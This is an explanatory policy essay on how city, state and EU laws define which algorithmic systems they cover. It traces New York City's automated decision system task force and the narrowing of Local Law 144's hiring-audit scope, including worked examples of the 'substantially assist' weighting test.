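# Who is covered? Scope disputes in city and state algorithm laws, and what they imply for frontier AI rules

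## What is a scope clause, and why is it fought over?

A scope clause is the part of a law that defines which systems, uses and parties the law covers. In laws on algorithms, it usually consists of a few definitions and a list of exemptions, sometimes with a numerical threshold. Other parts of the law set out the duties, such as publishing an inventory, commissioning an audit or warning a job applicant, but nobody owes them unless the scope clause applies. Drafters have found scope clauses unusually hard to write because the software ranges from a spreadsheet that ranks benefit claims to a model that writes programs, and no ordinary word separates the dangerous systems from the rest.

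American cities and states had trouble early on deciding which systems their algorithm laws should cover. New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force on the city's automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions or helps people make them. The task force soon stalled over which systems counted (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Other legislators have since tried to define hiring software, "high-risk" AI and, most recently, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Statutes usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, a set amount of arithmetic used in training. Whether the newer definitions will fail as some older ones did depends a good deal on how scope clauses work.

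### The parts of a scope clause

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, whom, where and when. For algorithm laws, it helps to divide scope slightly differently, into the technology, the use, the party, the exemptions, who decides whether a case is covered, and how the scope changes later.

The European Union's AI Act shows how the technology part of a scope clause can exclude simpler programs. The Act covers machine-based systems that run with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, this excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a concern that fixed scoring formulas and eligibility checks are therefore not covered. *What's in a Name?*, a survey of definitions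 by the Washington privacy group EPIC, points out that simpler systems are not necessarily less harmful.

Scope clauses often consider how a tool is used, because the same software can sort holiday photographs or job applicants. Several state bills of 2024 therefore apply only to tools used for a "consequential decision", roughly one about work, housing, credit and the like. Legislators must separately choose which parties to cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) collects the bills' differing definitions of a "deployer". The Illinois bill names state and local agencies alongside companies, while Virginia's refers to any person doing business in the state, which leaves it unclear whether the welfare department is covered.

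Exemptions then exclude some of what the definitions cover. The AI Act, for instance, exempts systems built solely for scientific research and many open-source systems.

Often the regulated company itself decides whether the definition covers its software, which is called self-classification. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts the ways a text can bring a general-purpose model into scope into five categories: a written description, a number such as training compute, the context of use, the kind of content produced, and formal designation by a public authority. Designation is the only one in which an official makes the decision from the start.

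The last issue is how a scope clause gets updated. The AI Act empowers the European Commission to amend its compute threshold. Without such a provision, a statute's scope stays fixed until the legislature votes to change it.

People fight over scope clauses because they are often easier to change than the duties are. A company that cannot talk a legislature out of an audit requirement gets the same result from a definition that leaves out its product, and fewer people notice. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites an estimate that bringing some systems into line with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. The business side pushes for narrower definitions, as in Much Shelist's *The Patchwork Problem* (2026), a law firm's complaint that most state legislatures define AI too broadly, while groups like EPIC push for broad ones. Aspen Digital, a policy program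 that traced the ancestry of legal definitions, found drafters reusing them wholesale in laws with quite different goals, so a compromise from one fight can turn up in a statute whose drafters never heard the argument.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A scope clause is over-inclusive if it covers systems that do not raise the concern behind the law, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that do. Most real clauses are both. Suppose a city runs 1,000 automated systems, of which 50 do serious harm. Suppose also that each system the law covers gets one review, which always finds any such harm.

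| | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 900 | 40 |
| Harmful systems covered | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless systems covered | 850 | 30 |
| Harmful systems missed | 0 | 40 |
| Reviews per harmful system found | 18 | 4 |

The narrow clause takes four reviews per harmful system caught, compared with 18 for the broad clause, but it leaves 40 harmful systems running that the broad clause would stop. Because those missed systems aren't counted in the ratio, it is more useful to compare the extra reviews with the extra systems stopped. The broad clause requires 860 more reviews, or 21.5 for each additional harmful system. It is the better choice if stopping one such system is worth more than 21.5 reviews. That is very plausible for software that wrongly cuts off disability payments, but probably not true for software that picks which leaflet to mail.

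All this assumes that someone does the 900 reviews. If the agency has staff for only 100 a year and can't tell which files to open first, it can expect to find five or six harmful systems in the first year under the broad clause. Under the narrow clause, it would find ten, with 60 reviews to spare. The broad clause does little to separate harmful systems from harmless ones, since one in 18 of the systems it covers is harmful, compared with one in 20 across the city.

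No legislature has these numbers when it votes, since nobody yet knows which systems are the 50. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that drafters instead decide whether they would rather cover too much or too little. For autonomous weapons, Weitzel would err toward covering too much, because the worst outcome is a developer who engineers around the rule. For telemarketing, Weitzel would err toward covering too little, accepting some extra nuisance calls to spare every app developer a few thousand dollars in compliance costs. This seems right, but it doesn't help drafters decide where to draw the line once they know which error they prefer.

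### Technique, function or effect

Many official documents have defined AI by comparing machines with people. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) coded 40 policy documents and surveyed AI researchers. They found that 57% of the definitions in the documents stressed human-like thought or behavior, while about two-thirds of the 86 researchers in one survey preferred definitions based on how well a system performs a specified task. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The sample included company and NGO guidelines, so these figures don't describe laws alone, but Weitzel's later review of 100 official texts found 36 that define AI as mimicking some human attribute.

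Comparing AI with people causes practical harm because it leads officials to overlook the ordinary tools they already own. Earlier work by three of the same researchers found that city employees did not think of automated license plate readers as AI, but 80% of the AI researchers Krafft and colleagues asked said they were. An employee told to list the city's AI could have left the readers out in good faith.

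A drafter can define a system by technique (how developers build it), function (what it does) or effect (how it affects people), instead of by its likeness to humans.

A scope clause based on technique is relatively easy to check, since an engineer can usually tell whether a product uses a neural network. But techniques change. Weitzel notes that a law on abusive images that named the leading image-generation method of 2018 would not have covered the leading method of 2024. Companies can also switch to techniques the law doesn't cover. Yew and colleagues recount that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get plants with similar qualities and stayed outside the rules. They call this "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They concede that little avoision of the AI Act has been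 documented so far because the Act is new, so they use examples from crops and cars instead.

Richardson (2022) argues in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* that judges, officials and the public may not know what terms like "linear regression" mean, and that such terms make choices about who gets what seem mathematical when they are often political.

Defining AI by its function is now the most popular approach, and the most disputed. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition, under which AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward human-defined objectives. Schuett considers that kind of definition highly over-inclusive. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Act's definition as deliberately aligned with the OECD's, and Weitzel argues that the Act's definition covers Microsoft Word and the video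 game Minecraft. By Weitzel's count, a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use definitions that would classify a sundial as AI, because it is an engineered system that generates an output.

The sundial joke is a weaker objection to the AI Act's broad definition than it seems. As Weitzel grants, the definition matters little until a system is also high-risk, because the heavy duties start there. A scope clause can define the technology broadly without great harm if it defines the covered uses narrowly. It is harder to defend the Act's wording against critics' complaints that it covers Microsoft Word and that it misses a rule-based benefits formula, because widening or narrowing the definition would fix at most one of those problems.

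Defining scope by a system's effect comes closest to what people care about. Richardson's narrower definition covers any government software that aids or replaces decisions affecting opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety, whatever method it uses. She shows that it includes teacher evaluation systems and gang databases, which could otherwise escape scrutiny. But effects can be hard to prove. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* asks that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable, and a system's effect on a person's opportunities often can't be observed or documented, especially before anyone has used the system.

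Schuett scores the options against six requirements, drawn partly from EU and US constitutional principles and partly from good drafting practice. The categories differ slightly from the three above. Schuett uses "application" to mean a use such as facial recognition, and "capability" to mean what a system can do, including making decisions with legal effect.

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | The term "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
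|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

These are one scholar's judgments, and some are generous. Capability gets a "yes" for precision because of easy cases, such as whether a robot can physically handle objects, but Schuett doubts that anyone could define general intelligence as precisely. The second row matters most, because everything fails there. Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems in law enforcement that use supervised learning (training on labeled examples). This reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion, because a system that fails to meet any one of the conditions is exempt. A police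 force whose vendor trains the system by some other method would have no obligations under the rule.

Richardson proposes two definitions. The comprehensive one covers any "formula" that aids a government decision, and is for laws that investigate through task forces, commissioned studies or inventories. The narrow one is for laws that ban or restrict systems or require audits. In the example of the 1,000 systems, listing a system takes far less work than reviewing it, so a city can list 900 and audit fewer. Listing every spreadsheet may still burden officials, and Richardson accepts that some tools merit exemption, testing the idea on spam filters and accounting software.

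Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition of "robot" exists. They would regulate "verbs, not nouns," for example by prohibiting dangerous driving whoever or whatever is at the wheel. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they would have courts do it case by case, and where it must have a definition, they want a regulator to write a short-lived one. Schuett replies that leaving the question to judges changes only who has to solve it. Rules about behavior also work best after something has gone wrong, such as a crash. An audit or registration duty has to apply beforehand, so the legislature must define who or what it covers.

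### Six ways to fail

Fixing one of these failures often causes another. For example, narrowing an unworkable definition lets vendors design products that fall just outside it.

1. The clause is too broad to administer, so the agency drowns in ordinary software or never starts.
2. Drafters narrow it, in the bill or in the agency's later rules, until few products remain inside.
3. Self-classification lets the regulated party decide whether the law applies, and it decides that the law does not.
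4. A vendor redesigns the product to fall outside, as Chrysler did, in an example from Yew and colleagues, by shaping a 2001 car to count as a light truck.
5. Nobody outside can observe coverage, so a missing audit may mean a violation or may mean that the law never applied.
6. The line goes out of date, because the technology moves and the text does not.

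## Why could New York City's task force not agree on what to regulate?

New York City's task force spent 18 months on the city's automated decision systems (ADS) without agreeing on what an ADS was. In its final report, the task force said the law's definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. Several members from outside city government instead blamed the disagreement on the city's refusal to tell them what systems it used. The record mostly supports those members, although a list of systems would not have settled all of the group's disagreements.

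### From publishing code to appointing a task force

The law began with a complaint about police staffing. James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee and represented the East Bronx, felt that his local precinct could not explain the formula behind its staffing. *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (Powles, 2017) reports that Vacca and two aides wrote a bill of about a hundred words, which he introduced in August 2017 as Int. 1696.

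The bill described algorithms very broadly but applied only to agencies that used them to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017), those agencies would have had to publish the algorithms' source code. They would also have had to run data submitted by the public and return the results. A benefits claimant, for example, could then have entered a slightly different income to see whether the answer changed.

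At a hearing that October, city officials said that the bill might not be feasible, that publishing code could expose the city's systems to attack, and that people could game the systems once they understood them. Technology companies objected to revealing trade secrets. Powles and two colleagues from Cornell Tech suggested a compromise that involved less than full disclosure of the code and more attention to the data behind it. The administration wasn't persuaded, and a spokeswoman for Mayor Bill de Blasio told Powles that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would breach the city's contracts and discourage other companies from working with the city.

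The drafters then tried a milder version. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a draft from that autumn would have created a task force and required the mayor to publish a list of every ADS in use, with its purpose and the decisions it assisted. The city would also have had to either plan the release of technical details or explain in writing why it could not release them. *Confronting Black Boxes* is a "shadow report" by critics of the official process, edited by Richardson for the AI Now Institute. The institute's co-founder, Meredith Whittaker, sat on the task force, so the report is a participant's account. But Powles, writing while the bill awaited the mayor's signature, also reports that the administration rejected an intermediate draft with extensive reporting requirements.

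| Version of the bill | What the city would have to disclose | Task force |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Source code, and results for data the public submits | None |
| Autumn 2017 draft | A list of systems and their purposes, plus technical details or reasons for withholding them | Yes |
| December 2017, as passed | Nothing about particular systems | Yes |

The city's stated objections fit the first version much better than the second. Listing the police's use of crime-forecasting software would not reveal source code, and the draft let the city withhold technical details if it gave reasons. Vacca explained that "many stakeholders" wanted to go more slowly. He was also in his last month in office because of term limits. The Council passed the final version 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature.

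Powles warned at the time that the task force would have to rely on agencies to volunteer information. She later told Government Technology that officials had chosen a task force because it was "the uncontroversial path."

### How a spreadsheet became an automated decision system

The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) defines an automated decision system (ADS) as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions." The definition includes algorithms derived from machine learning, other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques.

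In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) illustrated the difficulty with an employee who types figures into a spreadsheet, applies a summation formula and looks at the total. Adding up a column is an algorithm because it is a fixed procedure for reaching an answer, and the spreadsheet program is a computerized implementation of it. If the employee consults the total before deciding something, the program has assisted in making a decision, and the sum meets every part of the law's definition. It doesn't need to involve machine learning, because the law lists that only as one thing the term includes.

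The law also had a narrower category, the "agency automated decision system," which had to bear on "rules, policies or actions implemented that impact the public." Suppose one clerk uses a formula to total the office's paper orders, and another uses the same formula to total a family's income to see whether it qualifies for help with rent. Only the second total clearly bears on a decision that affects the public. The narrower category therefore excludes some trivial cases, but it still covers many others because most of what city agencies do affects the public.

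Neither definition imposed duties on anyone who used a spreadsheet. The definitions only set what the task force would study, and the first of the six topics the law assigned it was how to choose which agency systems should face any new procedures. The Council had thus provided for a broad category and a smaller regulated group within it, much like the pair of definitions Richardson would propose in 2022. But the fifth topic was a process for publishing information on "each agency automated decision system," with no exception for small ones, so a member who read that literally had reason to worry that it would cover spreadsheets.

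### The case for a narrow definition and the case for a broad one

Some members argued that a category this wide would distract the city from the tools the law was aimed at and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. They had a point, because the law called for ways to explain decisions to the people affected, test systems for bias, and archive old versions along with their data. Those steps are reasonable for software that selects buildings for inspection, but applying them to every total an office calculates would use up staff time needed for the dangerous systems. Even the word "decision" was hard to apply, because an agency's action often follows a series of smaller decisions.

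Other members wanted to keep the definition broad so that all relevant systems would be reviewed. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, Whittaker argued that whether something is an ADS should depend on its purpose and context of use, so spreadsheets could qualify. MuckRock gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors in a decision about benefits. Such a formula could cause a family to lose its income, even though it involves no machine learning.

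Albert Fox Cahn, a civil rights lawyer who attended in place of a member until January 2019, recounts the debate in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. He recalls officials warning of rules that would cover "every calculator and Excel document" and proposing to focus on algorithms and advanced machine learning instead. Cahn calls the warning a straw man, which seems too dismissive because the law's wording does reach ordinary spreadsheets. But he is right that the officials' alternative would have missed simple tools with serious effects. He also recalls debates over whether the police department's patrol guide, a set of written procedures, might count as automation. The law's word "computerized" would seem to exclude it, so the members were evidently arguing about what a definition should cover as well as what this one did.

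Advocates outside the task force wanted a broader definition than the law's. AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019) reproduces an August 2018 letter in which a coalition of researchers and civil rights groups proposed covering "any software, system, or process" meant to aid or replace human decision-making. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which had signed the letter, later told the task force that the law's definition was too limited.

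The coalition's answer to the spreadsheet problem was to let agencies exclude whole categories, such as short-lived Excel formulas, if they kept a public record of what they had excluded and why, and if the public could challenge the exclusions. This would have met much of the objection about workability, since one entry could have excluded thousands of formulas.

*Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (Greyerbiehl, 2020), a paper for the surveillance watchdog that Cahn founded, points out that the coalition agreed on its definition within weeks. The comparison with the task force is a little unfair, because the signatories largely wanted the same thing and none of them would have had to run a city agency under the definition. The task force had 20 members, including officials from the police, education and social services departments, and its report included only what they could all accept.

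### The April 2019 hearing and the missing list

The task force began meeting in the summer of 2018 and spent most of the following autumn and winter on the definition. Members from outside government meanwhile kept asking which systems the city used. The task force also developed "ADS Cards," forms on which a system's developers and operators would record details about it. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), the two members, both academic researchers on algorithms, said the city had made the group abandon the cards at the start of 2019 for reasons that remained unclear.

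The task force's chairs testified at a Council hearing on April 4, 2019, eleven months after the mayor appointed the task force. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the chair who ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, said the city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list of its systems. The chairs intended instead to develop criteria for what counted as an automated decision system. Under questioning, they admitted that the members had not agreed on a definition and had not reviewed any of the city's systems.

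Stoyanovich and Barocas told the Council that a report based on hypothetical examples would be "abstract and inapplicable in practice." Only the day before, officials had suggested that they might provide two examples, but they gave no date. The city had cited privacy and security concerns. The two members accepted that these mattered, but argued that nobody could weigh them without basic details of a real system and the specific risk of disclosing those details. They asked the Council to press the city and, if that failed, to amend the law so that members could legally demand information. *Open Algorithms Law* (Haven and Selbst, 2019), testimony for the research institute Data & Society, also urged the Council to make sure that the task force got details of the systems in use.

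The two sides disagreed about whether the task force was entitled to a list. The Council had removed the disclosure requirements before passing the law, and the final text protected proprietary information and police investigations. But Richardson notes that when the Council removed those requirements, city officials never said that a list would be outside the task force's remit. The text of the law neither required the city to provide a list nor prevented it from doing so.

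Cahn's more serious charge was that the city already had detailed documentation for dozens of systems and withheld it. A city spokesman replied in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and other sessions and had "completely misrepresented the facts." The claim about the documentation rests on Cahn's word, but the chairs themselves admitted the lack of examples.

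### The checklist, and four examples

At a public forum on May 30, the co-chairs announced a new attempt to agree on what to regulate. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force's *Checklist for Determining whether a Tool or System is an ADS/Agency ADS* breaks the law's two definitions into yes-or-no questions. An official first asks whether the tool is an algorithm, runs on a computer, and helps make a decision. If all three are true, the official asks whether an agency uses it for its rules, policies or actions, and whether the decisions have a "material impact" on an individual or a population. Signs of material impact include effects on legal rights or on eligibility for a benefit.

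The checklist then excludes programs that solely perform calculations for administrative convenience, "such as adding numbers rather than performing manual addition," and programs that simply organize information, "such as spreadsheets." This excludes the clerk totaling paper orders and also appears to exclude the clerk totaling a family's income, even though that total helps decide whether the family gets help with rent.

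A spreadsheet that combines income, rent and family size into a priority score is harder to classify. It does more than simplify arithmetic, so it arguably doesn't "solely" perform convenient calculations. But an agency that wanted to exclude it could point to the word "spreadsheets." The checklist also describes a decision as a determination made by a city official or employee. Read literally, that description leaves it unclear whether a test meant for automated decisions covers those made entirely by software.

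The checklist did not end the dispute. In June, the Legal Defense Fund wrote that members had said at the forum that the checklist lacked consensus. In November, the task force used a spreadsheet sum to show how unmanageable the law's definition was, even though the checklist it had published six months earlier excluded such sums. The checklist may have had other flaws, but it shows that an exception for simple arithmetic is not very hard to write.

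By the time it finished, the task force had worked out procedures for legal review and looked at four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Its report names the departments but doesn't describe the systems. A city spokeswoman cited the examples when she defended the process to MuckRock. Cahn (2020) testified the following January that the task force had never received a comprehensive list.

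### Was the definition really the obstacle?

The city had an argument for settling the definition before disclosing anything, because nobody can compile a complete inventory without knowing what belongs in it. An agency that took Local Law 49 literally might have had to report every office computer. The task force's final report gives the difficulty of identifying which tools met the definition as one reason some members were wary of reviewing examples.

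But a task force can study examples without a complete inventory. Software that forecasts crime would have qualified under the law's definition, the coalition's, the checklist's and probably even the narrower one that Cahn attributes to officials. In testimony that AI Now Institute also reproduces, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, noted that Vacca had cited predictive policing as a reason for creating the task force. The center had sued the police department for records about that technology. Although everyone involved knew which technology the center was asking about, the center waited a little over a year for a court order and then almost another year for some of the records.

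Outsiders also named systems without a settled definition. A week after the April hearing, AI Now published a chart of known uses in the city, compiled from news reports and other public documents. City & State's *Advocates and experts weigh in on ADS task force* reported that speakers at the first public forum later that month suggested definitions and gave examples such as bus lane cameras.

The best evidence is that the task force later reviewed its four examples without ever agreeing on a new definition, so the lack of one cannot have prevented an earlier review. According to the final report, legal protocols and approvals made the review possible. That fits the privacy and security reasons the city had given in the spring better than it fits the complaint about breadth.

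The missing information probably made the definition harder to settle, too. According to the final report, the law covered "a potentially unmanageable number" of tools, but nobody had counted them. With a list of even 50 real systems, members could have checked which ones each proposed definition covered and argued about the results that looked wrong. Without one, members who feared the law would cover too many spreadsheets and members who feared a loophole could each rely on imagined cases that supported their position.

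Even a full list would not have settled every disagreement. Members also split over how specific the recommendations should be and whether a new oversight body should have enforcement powers. People who disagree about how demanding a duty should be have good reason to disagree about who it should apply to, even when they have the same information. Because the report needed consensus, any sizable group could keep a proposal out. The task force acknowledged that it sometimes chose a more general recommendation over a more specific one to reach consensus.

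### A priority ranking and a new officer

In its final report, the task force kept the law's definition and proposed a set of questions for ranking systems by priority, "not a single definition." The questions include whether a system uses machine learning or personal information, how easily someone can explain it, what it saves, and how badly and for how long it could affect people. A diagram shows high-, medium- and low-priority systems, surrounded by others that are technically automated decision systems (ADS) but not worth managing. A dotted line marks the unclear boundary between ADS and ordinary software.

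Ranking makes sense when a city has too few staff to examine every system, and it allows a dangerous spreadsheet to rank above a harmless neural network. However, the task force did not say how to weigh its questions against each other. The spreadsheet that scores families for rent assistance would tend to rank low because it uses no machine learning and is easy to explain, but its effect on a family's finances would put it high. Some members wanted a more detailed framework, but the task force left the guidelines to a future central office. Agencies would then use those guidelines to choose their own highest-priority systems, subject to some quality checks. Agencies would again be classifying their own systems, this time by importance rather than by whether the rules cover them.

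De Blasio released the report on November 19, 2019. The same day, he issued Executive Order 50, which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations. A city spokesperson told Nextgov that the officer would continue the task force's work. Richardson told the same outlet that the mayor and the city were trying to look as if they had done something. Greyerbiehl found no budget for the position and no guarantee that the officer could obtain a full list of systems. A week after the order, Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as committee chair, introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their systems every year. The bill eventually became Local Law 35.

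The administration eventually adopted a working definition, which it could do without getting 20 people to agree. For the reports that agencies filed under Executive Order 50, the city used the term "algorithmic tool," which the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation describes as a partially or fully automated computerized system that uses algorithms.

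## How was the definition in the city's hiring-audit law narrowed and widened?

After its task force failed to agree on which city systems to regulate, New York turned to regulating software that helps employers choose whom to hire and promote. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly independent audit of each automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to test how its results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. Between 2020 and 2023, the City Council and then the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection changed the law's scope four times. Some changes widened it, but the most important one narrowed it by requiring, in many cases, that a tool's output count for more than any other single criterion for the tool to be covered.

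### From the seller to the employer

Laurie Cumbo, the Council's majority leader, introduced the bill, Int. 1894, in February 2020. *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the bill's definition, which covered systems "governed by statistical theory," from linear regression to neural networks, that automatically filter candidates to identify preferred ones. Anyone selling such a system in the city would have needed a bias audit from the past year. Employers would only have had to tell candidates that they had used the system.

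Critics already found this definition too narrow. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn (2020) asked the Council to expand it "dramatically" and attached a letter from 12 civil rights, labor and other groups. The groups objected that applicant tracking systems and digital personality tests did not fit cleanly within the bill. They suggested taking the broad definition that advocates had offered the task force and adapting it to employment decisions. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) opposed the bill altogether, arguing that hiring algorithms often reduce bias and that the bill did nothing about the unconscious bias of human recruiters.

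The Council passed a heavily rewritten version of the bill in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as software that uses AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics to produce "simplified output," such as a score. The software qualifies only if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then worked on defining those terms from September 2022 to April 2023.

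| Version | Tools | Decisions | Groups in the audit | Who needs the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, February 2020 | Statistical systems that automatically filter candidates | Hiring and any term, condition or privilege of employment | All those protected by city law, including by age and disability | Sellers |
| Law, November 2021 | Tools whose simplified output substantially assists or replaces discretion | Screening for hiring or promotion | Sex, race or ethnicity | Employers and employment agencies |
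| First draft rule, September 2022 | As in the law, if developers refined them by cross-validation or similar testing and employers' use meets a three-part test | As in the law | As in the law | As in the law |
| Second draft rule, December 2022 | As in September, with a narrower third part of the test | As in the law, with "screen" expressly limited to applicants and employees up for promotion | As in the law, with combinations such as Hispanic women spelled out | As in the law |
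| Final rule, April 2023 | As in December, without the cross-validation condition | As in December | As in December, but auditors may leave very small groups out of some calculations | As in the law |

The Council's rewrite widened the definition in one respect. Software that gives a recruiter a score without filtering anyone out arguably fell outside the original bill, but the law covers it if the score substantially assists the decision. Most of the other changes were cuts. The Council removed pay and scheduling decisions, as well as most of the protected groups.

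There was a practical case for using fewer groups, because auditors can't compare groups' selection rates without demographic data, and Crowell & Moring had pointed out that most employers had no duty to collect it on applicants. But using fewer groups left out people whom hiring software may well harm. In a coalition letter to the Council, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) warned that tools may reject disabled applicants who could do the job with reasonable accommodations. Such discrimination is hard to see when the tool relies on traits that look neutral, and the law's audit doesn't test for it.

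The final rule slightly reduced the number of groups that must be compared. When calculating impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, an auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's worked example, 41 of the 2,584 applicants counted by race or ethnicity are Native American, or about 1.6%, so an auditor could leave them out. The published summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for omitting them.

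The move from sellers to employers is harder to judge. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, attributes it mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to have their legal home in New York. There was also a statistical argument for involving employers. The 12 groups had written that an audit before sale could not establish whether a tool complied with the city's discrimination law, because the answer depends on who applies for a particular job. But they wanted audits to involve vendors too, and the Council gave vendors no duties. The law also changed the test for coverage from what a product does, as in the bill, to what each customer does with it.

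The Council also seems to have had the task force's spreadsheet problem in mind, since the law lists spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters as excluded tools. But the exclusion is for tools that neither support decisions nor materially affect people. A spreadsheet that scores job applicants does both, so the exclusion may cover only spreadsheets that were not a concern.

### Three ways to "substantially assist"

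The law doesn't define how much assistance is substantial. The department proposed an answer in September 2022, in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). In the version that it later adopted, an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" a decision only by doing one of three things:

1. relying solely on the tool's simplified output, with no other factors considered;
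2. using the output as one of a set of criteria and giving it more weight than any other criterion in the set;
3. using the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

A simplified output is a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The department excluded the output of tools that only translate or transcribe, so a program that turns a recorded interview into text falls outside the definition. A program that uses that text to rate the candidate's communication skills could fall within it.

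The first draft of the third test, issued in September, covered employers who used an output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The department deleted "or modify" in a second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), issued that December, saying it wanted the definition to be focused. Suppose an interview panel rates a candidate "strong," and a manager lowers the rating to "fair" after seeing a poor score from the software but still advances the candidate. The manager has used the score to modify the panel's conclusion without overruling it, so the December draft no longer covered this use.

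The department also changed its definition of "screen," which in September meant deciding whether "someone" should advance. In December, it replaced "someone" with a candidate or an employee up for promotion, and a candidate is a person who has already applied for a specific job. This may have changed little, because the law's own wording pointed the same way. But it removed any doubt that the definition excludes software that chooses who sees a job advertisement, which can shut people out before they have a chance to apply.

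### A résumé score worth 30 percent

An employer might rank applicants by a total score in which a résumé-scoring program and an interview each count for 30%, and references, a writing sample, experience and qualifications each count for 10%. Because the program ties with the interview for the heaviest weight, it does not count for "more than any other criterion" and falls outside the second test. Moving one percentage point from the interview to the program would bring it within the test.

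| How the employer uses the résumé score | Heaviest other criterion | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the total | Interview, 30% | No |
| 31% of the total | Interview, 29% | Yes, by weight |
| 45% of the total | Interview, 55% | No |
| 15% of the total | Seventeen criteria, each 5% | Yes, by weight |
| Alone, to cut the pool to 100 applicants | None | Yes, by sole reliance |

The third and fourth rows show an odd consequence of comparing single criteria. A tool whose score supplies nearly half the total can be exempt from an audit, while one whose score supplies 15% requires it. Coverage also depends on how the employer groups its criteria. If a résumé score counts for 30% and two interviews count for 20% each, the tool is covered. If the employer records the interviews as one criterion worth 40%, the tool isn't covered, although every applicant's total stays the same. The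 rule doesn't define "criterion", so it would be hard to show that the employer had done anything wrong.

The rule also doesn't define weight. Suppose the program gives résumés anywhere from 20 to 100 points, while interviewers give almost everyone between 70 and 80. If each score makes up 30% of the total, the program can move an applicant's total by up to 24 points, while the interview usually moves it by no more than three. The program then largely determines who ranks highest, even though the two criteria have the same stated weight.

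Some employers won't have percentages to compare. A manager who decides based on a score, a résumé and interview notes may not know which counted most, and an inspector would be even less likely to know. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, calls coverage "highly fact-specific" and recommends analyzing how employers weigh and use each tool's output in practice.

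The case in the last row of the table is easier to decide. In an example from the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer that uses software to screen résumés early in the process still needs an audit, even though it makes the final decision some other way. Windels Marx's *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI Hiring Tools*, another law firm's guide, similarly says the law likely applies when an employer advances the top 20 of 100 ranked résumés and rejects the other 80 solely because of the ranking.

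But an employer might not set a cutoff. A recruiter might start at the top of the ranking, read each résumé, and stop after finding enough good candidates. She would have considered factors other than the ranking only for the applicants whose résumés she read. The employer could say that nobody lost out solely because of the software, since the recruiter was free to keep reading. That seems a poor description of what happened to the applicant in 90th place, whose résumé she never read, but the rule doesn't clearly exclude the employer's argument.

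### Who asked for what

The department invited comments on each draft. Groves and colleagues, some of whom were commenters themselves, analyzed the 46 comments it received on the second draft in January 2023. They identified 13 civil society organizations, seven software developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Labor unions and other workers' groups were not well represented. Vendors and platforms generally thought the law too broad and burdensome, while civil society groups thought it too easy to escape. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, which industry commenters wanted to keep.

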